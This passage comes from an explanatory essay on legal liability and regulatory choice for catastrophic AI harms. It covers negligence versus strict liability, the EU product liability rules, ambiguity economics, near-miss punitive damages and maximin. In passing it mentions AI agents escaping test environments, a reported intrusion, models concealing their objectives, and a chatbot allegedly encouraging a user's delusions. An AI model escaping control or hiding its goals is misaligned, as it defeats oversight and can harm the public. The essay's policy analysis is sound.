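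Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as the careless act. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid reasoned similarly in a case about cricket, writing that people shouldn't play on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan adds that he has found no AI developer that answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. If they said they had released a model whose dangers they couldn't reduce, they would invite a jury to punish them for releasing it.

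I think Ramakrishnan is right that a court could reach this result, but his examples make it look easier than it would be. A drug company can count side effects among its patients, and the cricket club could count stray balls. A jury deciding whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release would have to weigh an unknown chance of catastrophe against uncertain benefits, such as better medical diagnosis. Holding the model back might cost billions of dollars, which puts the decision in the part of the table where the range doesn't settle the question. A jury could still find the developer negligent, but the developer would have had little way of knowing that beforehand.

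### Abnormally dangerous activities

If a court classed the developer's work as abnormally dangerous, strict liability would apply and the families would not have to prove that the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, both of which can hurt the neighbours even when people take care.

Many American courts look to the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, for guidance. The most recent one sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A judge may regard a very small chance of an enormous harm as highly significant, so the first condition doesn't require an exact probability. But a judge who believed the chance was 1 in a billion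 would probably decide differently from one who believed it was 1 in 100.

Ramakrishnan sees other obstacles, which would remain even if everyone knew the odds. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In a 1985 case about a gun, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. A developer whose customer used a chatbot to plan an attack could make the same argument. The argument would be much weaker if the model escaped while the developer was using it internally, as happened in some of the 2026 incidents, because the developer would then be the user.

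The second condition may become harder to meet as AI spreads. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model, and that Chinese open-source models would do so within a year and a half. If many firms develop equally dangerous models, a court may decide that the activity is in common use, even though the public would be in more danger.

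A court would also have to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, and one that sends emails efficiently doesn't. Ramakrishnan raises the case of a model that both attackers and defenders can use to find weaknesses in sophisticated software. He thinks a court could draw the line only by judging how much harm to expect and whether the benefits justify it, much as in a negligence case. A statute could remove the obstacles in the Restatement, but legislatures would still have to draw this line.

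### When a criminal used the model

If a terrorist follows a chatbot's advice and releases a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist, not the company, killed the victims. Courts are often sympathetic to such arguments when the defendant sold an ordinary product. A car dealer, for example, doesn't have to find out whether customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI tutor that teaches coding so well that a beginner can rob somebody's crypto wallet, and he doubts that any court would hold the developer liable merely for making the theft possible.

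The argument is weaker when the crime is the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. Under a long-standing rule in the Restatement, a third person's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Frontier developers test whether their models can help with making biological weapons because they expect some users to want that help. Ramakrishnan thinks the extent of developers' liability for misuse is unsettled, but he disagrees with some people in the industry who think there should be none.

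The families must also prove that the model made a difference, since the terrorist might have succeeded with a textbook or a rival's model. The answer depends on how many times likelier the model made success, not on the unknown odds of a catastrophe. Suppose attackers like this one succeed 1 time in a million without the model and 3 times in a million with it. Two of every three successes with the model would not have happened without it, so it probably made the difference in this one. The answer would be the same if the chances were 1 and 3 per cent. Some American courts reason this way about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of disease. Researchers can estimate how much a model helps more easily than how often people will attempt attacks, although the studies of biological weapons discussed earlier disagree even about how much models help.

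In a negligence case, the families must show that the developer's carelessness made a difference, not just that its model contributed to the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, they have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the firm to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this will be very difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the burden of proof when a defendant was clearly negligent. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is wrong because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

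Missing records could still defeat the claim. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users ask. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, investigators may never learn whether an attacker used it. Publishing is the riskier way to release a model, yet it can make the developer's responsibility harder to prove, though a jury might count that choice as evidence of carelessness.

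### The first AI cases

American courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots that allegedly harmed individuals. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of product liability. At that early stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the death was foreseeable.

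The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a rival's model. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and taken reasonable steps to make it safe. Neither argument depends on how likely any particular suicide was. If the case depends on whether the company cut short its own tests, a jury can decide it from emails and schedules, as a jury could after a catastrophe.

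In another suit against OpenAI, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot encouraged a man's delusions about his mother, and that he then killed her. This case is closer to a catastrophe in one respect, because the victim was not the chatbot's user. But suicide and delusion are familiar dangers, and millions of chatbot conversations provide data about them. Victims of a bioweapon attack would get much less help from a ruling that these deaths were foreseeable than from OpenAI's own published warnings about biological weapons.

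Ramakrishnan would make some of these cases easier to prove. Under an existing doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. This is hard to apply to an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases to show what ordinarily causes one. He would instead let a jury infer carelessness if the model did something that would be a serious crime for a human. This could help the victims of an AI system that attacked a hospital on its own initiative. It would do less for the victims of a terrorist who got accurate answers from a chatbot, because the model may not have malfunctioned in any obvious way.

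### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It came into force in December 2024 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a product under those rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence by AI firms easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

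Under the revised directive, a victim must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A crime by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

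The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a firm can't rely on its own ignorance. The test also applies for as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating a model on its own servers may have to keep up with new research after release.

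This defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, so a developer cannot establish it just by showing that nobody knew the probability of harm. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court applied the 1985 directive to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, even though they at first had no way to tell which bags did. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows models sometimes conceal their objectives could not rely on the defence just because it was unable to tell whether a particular model would. However, an EU court need not follow the English decision. A developer might also succeed if the harm came from a kind of behaviour that no researcher had described.

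The directive lets member states abolish the defence for some products, so the outcome could depend on the country. A model that escaped during internal testing would probably fall outside the directive, because the developer had not yet supplied it to anyone. Open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity would probably fall outside it too.

### Claims that nobody could bring or collect

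Almost all these claims begin after people have been hurt. A court could in principle order a developer to stop before any harm occurs, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the US Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", while accepting that a substantial risk is sometimes enough. People who feared an AI catastrophe would struggle to prove either without a well-founded probability. Better estimates might still not get them into court, because even a proven chance of 1 per cent a year might be too low.

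After the catastrophe, the developer might well be unable to pay a judgment against it. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a firm's solvency usually limits its liability in practice. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion catastrophe, the victims could recover at most 10% of their losses, whether the court applied Hand's formula, strict liability or the European directive.

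Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the government, or independent experts with legal powers, must check developers' precautions before anyone is harmed. RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) are also cautious about relying on existing law. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, they describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI harms as uncertain. In the worst case, the catastrophe would destroy the developer and the courts or kill everyone who might have sued, so no change in the rules of proof would make the firm pay.

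## Which liability rule works best when the odds are unknown?

Because court rulings come too late to prevent a catastrophe, economists judge liability rules mainly by how much care they lead firms to take beforehand. In 1980 Steven Shavell compared strict liability with negligence by this measure. If everyone knows the odds and the firm can pay for the harm, both rules lead the firm to take the best level of care.

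Suppose an accident with a new AI model would cost other people $1 billion. If the developer takes no care, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, and every $6.9 million it spends on care halves that chance. Let *c* be its spending on care and *l* the loss, both in millions of dollars, so that *l* = 1,000. The chance of an accident is then

*p*(*c*) = 0.1e<sup>−*c*/10</sup>.

Society does best when the total of care and expected harm, *c* + *p*(*c*)*l*, is as low as possible. More care is worthwhile until the last dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens when

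−*p*′(*c*)*l* = 1,

where *p*′(*c*) is the rate at which care changes the chance of an accident. The answer is $23.0 million of care. The chance of an accident is then 1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 million, and the total is $33.0 million.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the care and the harm, so it also wants the lowest total and spends $23.0 million on care. Now suppose the rule is negligence and the court sets due care at $23.0 million. A developer that complies pays only for the care. If it spends any less, it also pays for accidents, and its expected costs are at least $33.0 million, so it complies.

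### A firm that half-trusts its own estimate

Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, dropped the assumption that the injurer fully trusts the odds. In his model, the injurer has an estimate *p*(*c*) but lacks confidence in it. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe its attitude. The first, δ, is its lack of confidence, so it gives its own estimate a weight of only 1 − δ. The second, α, is its pessimism, which determines how it divides the remaining weight between the worst outcome and the best. With a fixed loss and strict liability, the firm acts as if its costs were

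*c* + (1 − δ)*p*(*c*)*l* + δα*l*.

The last term represents the firm's fear that an accident will happen whatever its estimate implies. Care doesn't reduce this term, so it has no effect on how much care the firm takes. The firm stops spending when

−(1 − δ)*p*′(*c*)*l* = 1.

The firm therefore takes too little care whenever δ is above zero, however pessimistic it is. If δ and α are both 0.5, the firm acts as if it expected to pay an extra $250 million in damages. That may lead it to abandon the model. But if it goes ahead, it takes no more care than an optimist would, because extra spending on care would not reduce that $250 million.

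| Lack of confidence (δ) | Care under strict liability | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23.0 million | 1% | $33.0 million |
| 0.5 | $16.1 million | 2% | $36.1 million |
| 0.8 | $6.9 million | 5% | $56.9 million |

Negligence works better here. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the firm is a complete optimist, with α at 0. If it ignores the standard, it will spend $16.1 million on care and expect to pay $10 million in damages, since it gives only half weight to the 2 per cent chance of an accident. The total of $26.1 million is more than the $23.0 million cost of complying, so the firm complies. A pessimistic firm has even more reason to comply, because it expects higher damages and complying removes all of its liability.

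Negligence can fail too. An optimistic firm with δ at 0.8 would rather spend $6.9 million on care and accept liability than meet the standard, because it expects a total cost of $16.9 million. But the rule fails only if the firm is almost purely optimistic. If α were 0.01, the firm's fear would add $8 million to the cost of ignoring the standard, and it would comply. Even a complete optimist complies unless δ is above about 0.63.

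Teitelbaum found that neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient under ambiguity, but that negligence is more robust. He also designed a liability rule that adjusts for ambiguity. If the loss is fixed, one adjustment that works is to set damages under strict liability at *l*/(1 − δ). The higher damages exactly offset the low weight the firm gives its estimate, so it again spends $23.0 million. Damages would be $2 billion for the firm with δ at 0.5 and $5 billion for the firm with δ at 0.8.

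To set these damages, the court needs to know how little the firm trusts its own estimate of the chance of an accident, though not the chance itself. The court can't read that distrust directly from accounts or test results, and a firm would have a strong incentive to claim complete confidence. The higher damages would also make a pessimistic firm more fearful, which might lead it to give up a model that was worth releasing.

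### When care makes the accident smaller

The usual approach assumes that care lowers the chance of an accident. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, asked how a firm that doesn't know this chance could know how care changes it, and built a model in which care reduces the damage instead. Their objection is reasonable, but it isn't decisive for AI, because a developer might learn from tests that a safeguard blocks half of all attempts to misuse its model, even if it doesn't know how many attempts there will be.

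Pessimism matters once care reduces the damage, because the firm can then make the accident it fears less costly. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of an accident is π whatever anyone does, and the best level of care is π/2. Under strict liability, the firm chooses

[δα + (1 − δ)π]/2.

This is too much care if α is greater than π, and too little if α is smaller. If π is 1 per cent and δ and α are both 0.5, the firm takes about 25 times the best level of care. If α is instead 0, it takes half the best level. When accidents are rare, even slight pessimism therefore makes a firm spend too much on care.

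An AI developer can take both kinds of precaution. Testing a system before release mainly reduces the chance of an accident, while a reliable emergency shutdown mainly reduces the damage. If these models describe developers well, a pessimistic developer under strict liability would spend too little on testing and too much on emergency shutdown.

Chakravarty and Kelsey also found negligence more robust. In a second version of their example, a completely optimistic firm facing a 25 per cent chance of an accident meets the standard unless δ is above 0.94. They note that people are most likely to welcome ambiguity when they face losses and very unlikely events, so optimism could be common among firms that risk a catastrophe.

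Negligence works less well, however, when courts can't observe everything that affects the danger. In the paper's example, a court can check whether a drilling rig met safety standards, but it may not be able to check the quality of the cement in the well. A driller that met the visible standards will owe nothing for an accident, so liability gives it no reason to buy better cement. Under strict liability, it would owe damages for an accident caused by bad cement. AI development probably involves many choices that are similarly hard to check, such as how long engineers spend investigating a strange test result.

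The authors propose a combined rule for this problem:

- If the firm took due care and the damage is below a threshold, the victims bear the loss.
- If the firm took too little care, it pays for the loss.
- If the damage is above the threshold, the firm pays for the loss and a fine on top, even if it took due care. The fine goes to the victims.

A firm that dislikes ambiguity gives the fine extra weight and makes its hidden choices more carefully. In this model, victims can also take precautions. They dislike ambiguity too, so they focus on the outcome in which they get nothing, and they stay careful.

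The right fine depends on how much the firm dislikes ambiguity, which is hard for a court to measure. Chakravarty and Kelsey reply that courts already put money values on subjective things, such as the loss of a limb, and that even a fine below the ideal would be an improvement. But they accept that both the combined rule and the robustness of negligence depend on how they model ambiguity. Neither result holds in another widely used model.

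### If the court doesn't know the odds either

In both models, the firm is unsure of the odds, but the court sets due care at the right level. Chakravarty and Kelsey justify this assumption by noting that a court may have data on many similar accidents, while each firm may never have had one. That is plausible for road accidents, but no court has data on AI catastrophes.

In the first example, suppose the court believes that every chance of an accident is a tenth of the true figure. It then concludes that even the first dollar of care is barely worth spending, and sets due care at zero. The firm spends nothing, and the chance of an accident stays at 10 per cent. Care and expected harm total $100 million, compared with $56.9 million under strict liability for the least confident firm in the table.

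If the court instead overestimates the chance of an accident tenfold, it will set due care at $46.1 million. A firm that knows and trusts the true odds would rather spend $23.0 million and pay for any accident, so the mistake does no harm. But a firm with δ and α at 0.5 would comply and spend twice the best amount.

Negligence works better if the court knows more than the firm, and strict liability is likely to work better if the firm knows more. A frontier developer usually knows more about its model than a judge does, which is a good argument for strict liability, although the developer may not know much either.

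### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Liability rules also determine who has to live with the uncertainty. In Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, disliking unknown odds is a reasonable preference, and the discomfort they cause is a real cost. The model expresses that cost as the amount someone would pay to avoid the uncertainty:

½ρσ<sub>*p*</sub><sup>2</sup>*d*<sup>2</sup> + ½θσ<sub>μ</sub><sup>2</sup>*d*<sup>2</sup>.

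Here *d* is the loss the person may have to bear. In the first term, ρ is the person's dislike of risk, and σ<sub>*p*</sub><sup>2</sup> measures the risk that remains even if the average estimate of the odds is right. In the second term, θ is the person's dislike of ambiguity, and σ<sub>μ</sub><sup>2</sup> measures how widely their possible estimates of the odds vary.

Under negligence, a firm that takes due care leaves all this uncertainty with the victims. Franzoni therefore finds strict liability better when the firm minds uncertainty less than the victims do and can estimate the odds more precisely. Negligence is better when the harm is spread over many people, because the cost of uncertainty to each person rises with the square of that person's loss. If a million similar people share a $1 billion loss equally, the total cost of the uncertainty is a millionth of what it would be if one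 of them bore the whole loss.

Correlated losses strengthen the case for negligence. Suppose a million people each risk losing $1,000. If a firm is liable for all the losses and everyone loses at once, the variance of its payments is a million times as large as it would be with independent losses. This could favour negligence for an AI failure that costs each of a million customers a modest sum. The argument doesn't carry over to an epidemic that kills a million people, because each victim loses everything. It is also weaker when the firm is a large company whose shareholders can spread its losses among themselves.

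Firms and victims may also disagree about the odds. *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021) examines the case where both sides hold reasonable beliefs and no evidence can show which is right. Suppose a developer thinks the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident is 1 in 10,000, while the public thinks it is 1 in 100. A promise to pay for the accident costs the developer $100,000 a year by its own estimate, but is worth $10 million a year to the public. Strict liability is then the better rule, and damages should exceed the harm, because the public values each extra dollar of compensation far more than the developer expects it to cost.

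If the developer is more worried than the public, the ranking reverses and negligence is better, with due care based on the public's beliefs. This is because a promise to pay would cost the developer more than the public thinks it is worth. The reversal could matter for AI, because some developers' leaders are openly pessimistic. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and much of the public may think it is lower.

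Franzoni assumes that nobody can manipulate these beliefs. If courts applied the theory, a developer that wanted to avoid strict liability could exaggerate its fears. The theory also treats liability partly as a bet between people who disagree. To address the objection that one side of such a bet must be wrong, Franzoni tests his results against a stricter standard, under which a change must also benefit both sides on some belief they could share. Replacing strict liability with negligence meets this standard whenever it is efficient in the ordinary sense. Raising damages above the harm may not, if it makes the firm spend too much on precautions.

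### An experiment with 122 people

In 2015, Pannequin and Ropaul tested the two rules on 122 people, mostly students, at a university near Paris (*Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*). For each decision, a participant had 10,000 units of experimental money, worth €10, and ran an activity that might damage the environment. They could spend up to 1,000 units to reduce the damage. Any damage would be 10,000 units if they spent nothing and 4,200 if they spent 400.

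In some rounds, participants knew that the chance of an accident was 10 per cent. In others, it could be 0, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the unknown colours of two balls in an urn. Participants paid for any damage under strict liability, but under negligence they paid nothing if they had spent at least 400 units on precautions, the amount the researchers treated as best. In some rounds they could also buy insurance.

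| | Exactly 400 under strict liability | Exactly 400 under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds, no insurance | 12.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown odds, no insurance | 10.4% | 76.0% |
| Known odds, insurance available | 17.2% | 70.0% |
| Unknown odds, insurance available | 22.4% | 69.4% |

Negligence did far better by this measure whether or not participants knew the odds, so unknown odds explain little of the gap. The result with known odds also contradicts the standard prediction that the two rules work equally well. A simpler explanation is that negligence gave participants a target. Anyone who spent 400 units instead of 300 escaped liability completely, while under strict liability the extra 100 units only reduced the possible damage from 5,200 to 4,200.

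The measure also makes strict liability look worse than it should. At a 10 per cent chance of an accident, spending 300 units gives a total expected cost of 300 + 520 = 820, and spending 400 gives 400 + 420 = 820. The two amounts are equally good for society, but Pannequin and Ropaul counted 300 as too little. Spending 500 gives 840, only 20 units more. With unknown odds and no insurance, 63.9 per cent of choices under strict liability were above 400, compared with 4.1 per cent under negligence. Some of this extra care may have cost society very little.

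Under strict liability with unknown odds, the share of participants who spent less than 400 units on care rose from 25.7 to 48.6 per cent when they could buy insurance. The price of insurance didn't depend on how much care they took, so they used it partly as a substitute for care. This suggests that insurers would need to inspect AI developers' precautions and price policies accordingly.

The results are weak evidence of how a company would treat a catastrophe. Only 8.2 per cent of the participants were averse to ambiguity, while 42.6 per cent liked it. In the study, taking care reduced the damage from an accident but not its likelihood, and the researchers did not allow for insolvency.

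### What changes if the firm can't pay

None of this work is specifically about AI. Chakravarty and Kelsey had oil spills and other environmental accidents in mind, and Franzoni's 2015 model was mainly for illnesses caused by toxic substances. Applying the results to frontier developers is an inference, and it is weakest for the largest losses, because Teitelbaum assumes that the injurer can pay.

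In the first example, a shortage of assets reduces care under strict liability in the same way as a lack of confidence. A fully confident firm with only $500 million to lose spends $16.1 million on care, the same as a rich firm with δ at 0.5. A firm with both problems spends only $9.2 million, and the chance of an accident is 4 per cent.

Negligence can still work when a firm's assets fall further short of the loss. A fully confident firm meets the standard as long as it has at least $368 million, or about 37 per cent of the loss. But if it has only a tenth of the loss, like the developer in the earlier $5 trillion example, it will spend nothing under either rule. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the firm already expects to lose everything it has if it is held liable.

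### Paying for catastrophes through near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for developers, together with punitive damages for near misses. These are smaller accidents that show the developer also risked a catastrophe too large to insure or compensate. The damages would make developers pay for that risk earlier, while they still can. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement.

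Suppose AI agents sometimes break out of their test environment, and for every 1,000 break-outs that do modest damage, one causes a $5 trillion catastrophe. The developer would pay for the modest damage each time, plus $5 billion in punitive damages. After 1,000 near misses, it would have paid $5 trillion in punitive damages, which is the harm from the one catastrophe it could never have paid for at once. More generally, let *q* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *m* the number of near misses expected each year. The punitive damages for each near miss should be

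*qH*/*m*.

The developer then pays an average of *qH* a year, the expected harm from catastrophes. This gives it a reason to prevent them even if one would bankrupt it.

Nobody knows *q*, but this is slightly less of a problem than it seems, because the court needs only the ratio *q*/*m*, the number of catastrophes to expect for each near miss. It could estimate this ratio without knowing how many near misses there will be. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, experts could study what the agents did, what stopped them, and how much worse the outcome might easily have been.

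But the ratio is also very uncertain. If the chance that an intrusion leads to mass deaths could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, the punitive damages for a $5 trillion catastrophe could range from $50 billion down to $50,000.

Weil accepts that the estimates would be rough, but he argues that ignoring uninsurable harm amounts to setting its expected cost at zero, which is certainly too low. He adds that anyone who regulates AI in advance also has to judge how large the danger is.

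The first example gives his reply some support. If a solvent, fully confident firm expects to pay ten times the harm, it will spend $46.1 million on care. Care and expected harm then total $47.1 million, about $14 million more than the minimum. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, it will spend nothing on care, and the total will be $67 million above the minimum. Setting damages too high is therefore the less costly mistake here, unless it makes the firm abandon a useful model.

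That helps a court that is unsure by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of a million. For a new kind of near miss, the punitive damages would depend mostly on which experts the jury believed. A developer couldn't predict the amount but would know that near misses could be very expensive, which may be enough to persuade it to repair a leaky test environment.

The proposal would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If an intrusion did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Even if courts allowed such awards, developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. Some catastrophes may also come without a near miss, and the developer would then have paid nothing towards them.

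## How should a regulator choose when the odds are missing?

A regulator can demand precautions before any accident or near miss, but it must decide which ones are worth their cost. Suppose a proposed rule would make every frontier model pass six months of outside safety testing before release. The rule would cost society $10 billion a year, mostly because useful models would arrive later. Without the rule, a dangerous model could do $5 trillion of damage. Assume for now that the tests would catch every dangerous model. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the rule prevents $50 billion of expected harm a year and is well worth its cost. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the rule prevents only $0.5 billion a year, which is less than it costs.

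Scholars have proposed several ways to choose without knowing the probability. Sunstein (2024) reviews the main ones in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and calls the essay's closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

### Treating every outcome as equally likely

Under the principle of insufficient reason, people who have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another should give each the same probability. If the regulator lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets 50 per cent, and the rule prevents $2.5 trillion of expected harm a year. But if an economist divided "no catastrophe" into nine outcomes, from a slump to a boom, catastrophe would get only 10 per cent, although nobody had learned anything about AI.

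Starting from a range doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier range of 0.01 to 1 per cent, treating every yearly chance as equally likely gives an average of about 0.5 per cent, so the rule prevents $25 billion of expected harm a year and passes. The regulator could instead describe the same range as one catastrophe every 100 to 10,000 years and treat every interval as equally likely. The average yearly chance is then about 0.05 per cent, so the rule prevents only $2.3 billion a year and fails.

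Sunstein cites evidence that people in surveys follow the principle, but he considers the principle essentially arbitrary. If we know nothing about the probabilities, we have no reason to think they are equal.

### Break-even analysis

A regulator can also ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. This is the comparison in Hand's formula, applied to a whole industry. The break-even chance here is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2 per cent a year. The regulator should adopt the rule if the whole range of plausible chances lies above 0.2 per cent, and reject it if the whole range lies below.

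The method also works when the size of the benefit is uncertain. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulation should go ahead. By the same reasoning, he would not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

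Sunstein recommends break-even analysis only for bounded uncertainty. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and that range includes the break-even point of any rule that costs less than the harm it would prevent. A narrower range doesn't always settle the choice either. If the chance is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, it could still be above or below the break-even point of 0.2 per cent.

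The break-even point also depends on how well the rule works. If outside testing catches only one dangerous model in ten, the chance of a catastrophe has to be at least 2 per cent for the rule to pay for itself, and the regulator should reject the rule if the chance is below that. Researchers can study how well testing works without knowing the odds of a catastrophe, for example by building a hidden danger into a model and seeing whether the testers find it.

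### Waiting for evidence

Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, suggested in 2003 that an agency short of data might defer its decision and study the problem further, but warned that delay and research have costs. The government replaced that version in 2023, but the White House (2025) ordered its return.

Waiting is most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model for anyone to download, after which nobody could recall it. Publication would bring $100 billion of benefits over the model's life, but a dangerous model would do $5 trillion of damage. A year's study would reveal whether the model is dangerous, at a cost of $10 billion in delayed benefits. If the regulator's credence that the model is dangerous is 0.5 per cent, its choices have these expected values:

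- Publishing now is worth $100 billion − $25 billion = $75 billion.
- Never publishing is worth nothing.
- Waiting a year, and publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 0.995 × $90 billion ≈ $89.6 billion.

A regulator that compared only "now" with "never" would allow publication, although waiting is worth $14.6 billion more. Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the idea to show why a society should hesitate before developing wilderness it could not restore. But the calculation still depends on a credence. At 0.1 per cent, publishing now would be worth $95 billion and waiting $89.9 billion.

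A regulator can allow a partial release. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. They found that the society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

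Regulations can be hard to reverse too. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* recommends treating the postponement of a regulation as an option with its own value. Option value can therefore favour delaying either the model's release or the rule, depending on which would be harder to undo. Release is clearly harder to undo for a model that anyone can download, but the answer is less obvious for one that runs only on the developer's servers.

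Waiting also has to produce evidence. We would learn almost nothing from a few more years without a catastrophe, as the earlier calculation showed. We could learn more from laboratory tests and investigations of near misses, but some dangers may appear only once many people use a model, and holding it back would also delay learning about those.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin needs no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in situation *s*, the regulator chooses the *a* with the highest min<sub>*s*</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*).

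| | No model is dangerous | A model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the testing rule | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Don't adopt it | 0 | −$5 trillion |

A regulator using maximin would adopt the rule, because losing $10 billion is better than losing $5 trillion. It would do so even if the rule cost $4 trillion a year. But if the tests could miss even one dangerous model in a hundred, the worst case with the rule would be a catastrophe plus the cost of testing, or $5.01 trillion. The regulator would then reject the rule, even though it would prevent 99 per cent of catastrophes. This is a serious defect in maximin as a guide to AI policy, because most precautions make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

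In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version, which compares expected losses at the least favourable probability in the range. If the range is 0.01 to 1 per cent, the regulator uses 1 per cent, and the expected loss without the rule is $50 billion. If testing catches half of all dangerous models, the expected loss with the rule is $10 billion + $25 billion = $35 billion, so the regulator adopts it. This avoids the defect, but the decision now depends on the top of the range. If critics persuaded the regulator that the top was 0.1 per cent, it would reject the rule.

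The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He imagined a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible, so that people can't demand precautions against any disaster they can imagine. He thought climate change met the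 conditions. A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that his principle captures our intuitions about precaution and proposes a handful of practices from navigation instead.

The testing rule arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It is much harder to argue that people care little about losing $10 billion a year, especially if some of that loss is medical treatment that arrives too late. A $50 million test would fit Gardiner's principle better.

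### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, from what he regards as the weakest to the strongest. The first is that maximin is trivial, because nobody needs a principle to justify spending a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely like this, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains. Anyone who wants to use maximin for AI must therefore defend it when it requires giving up large gains, where Rawls's condition about gains fails.

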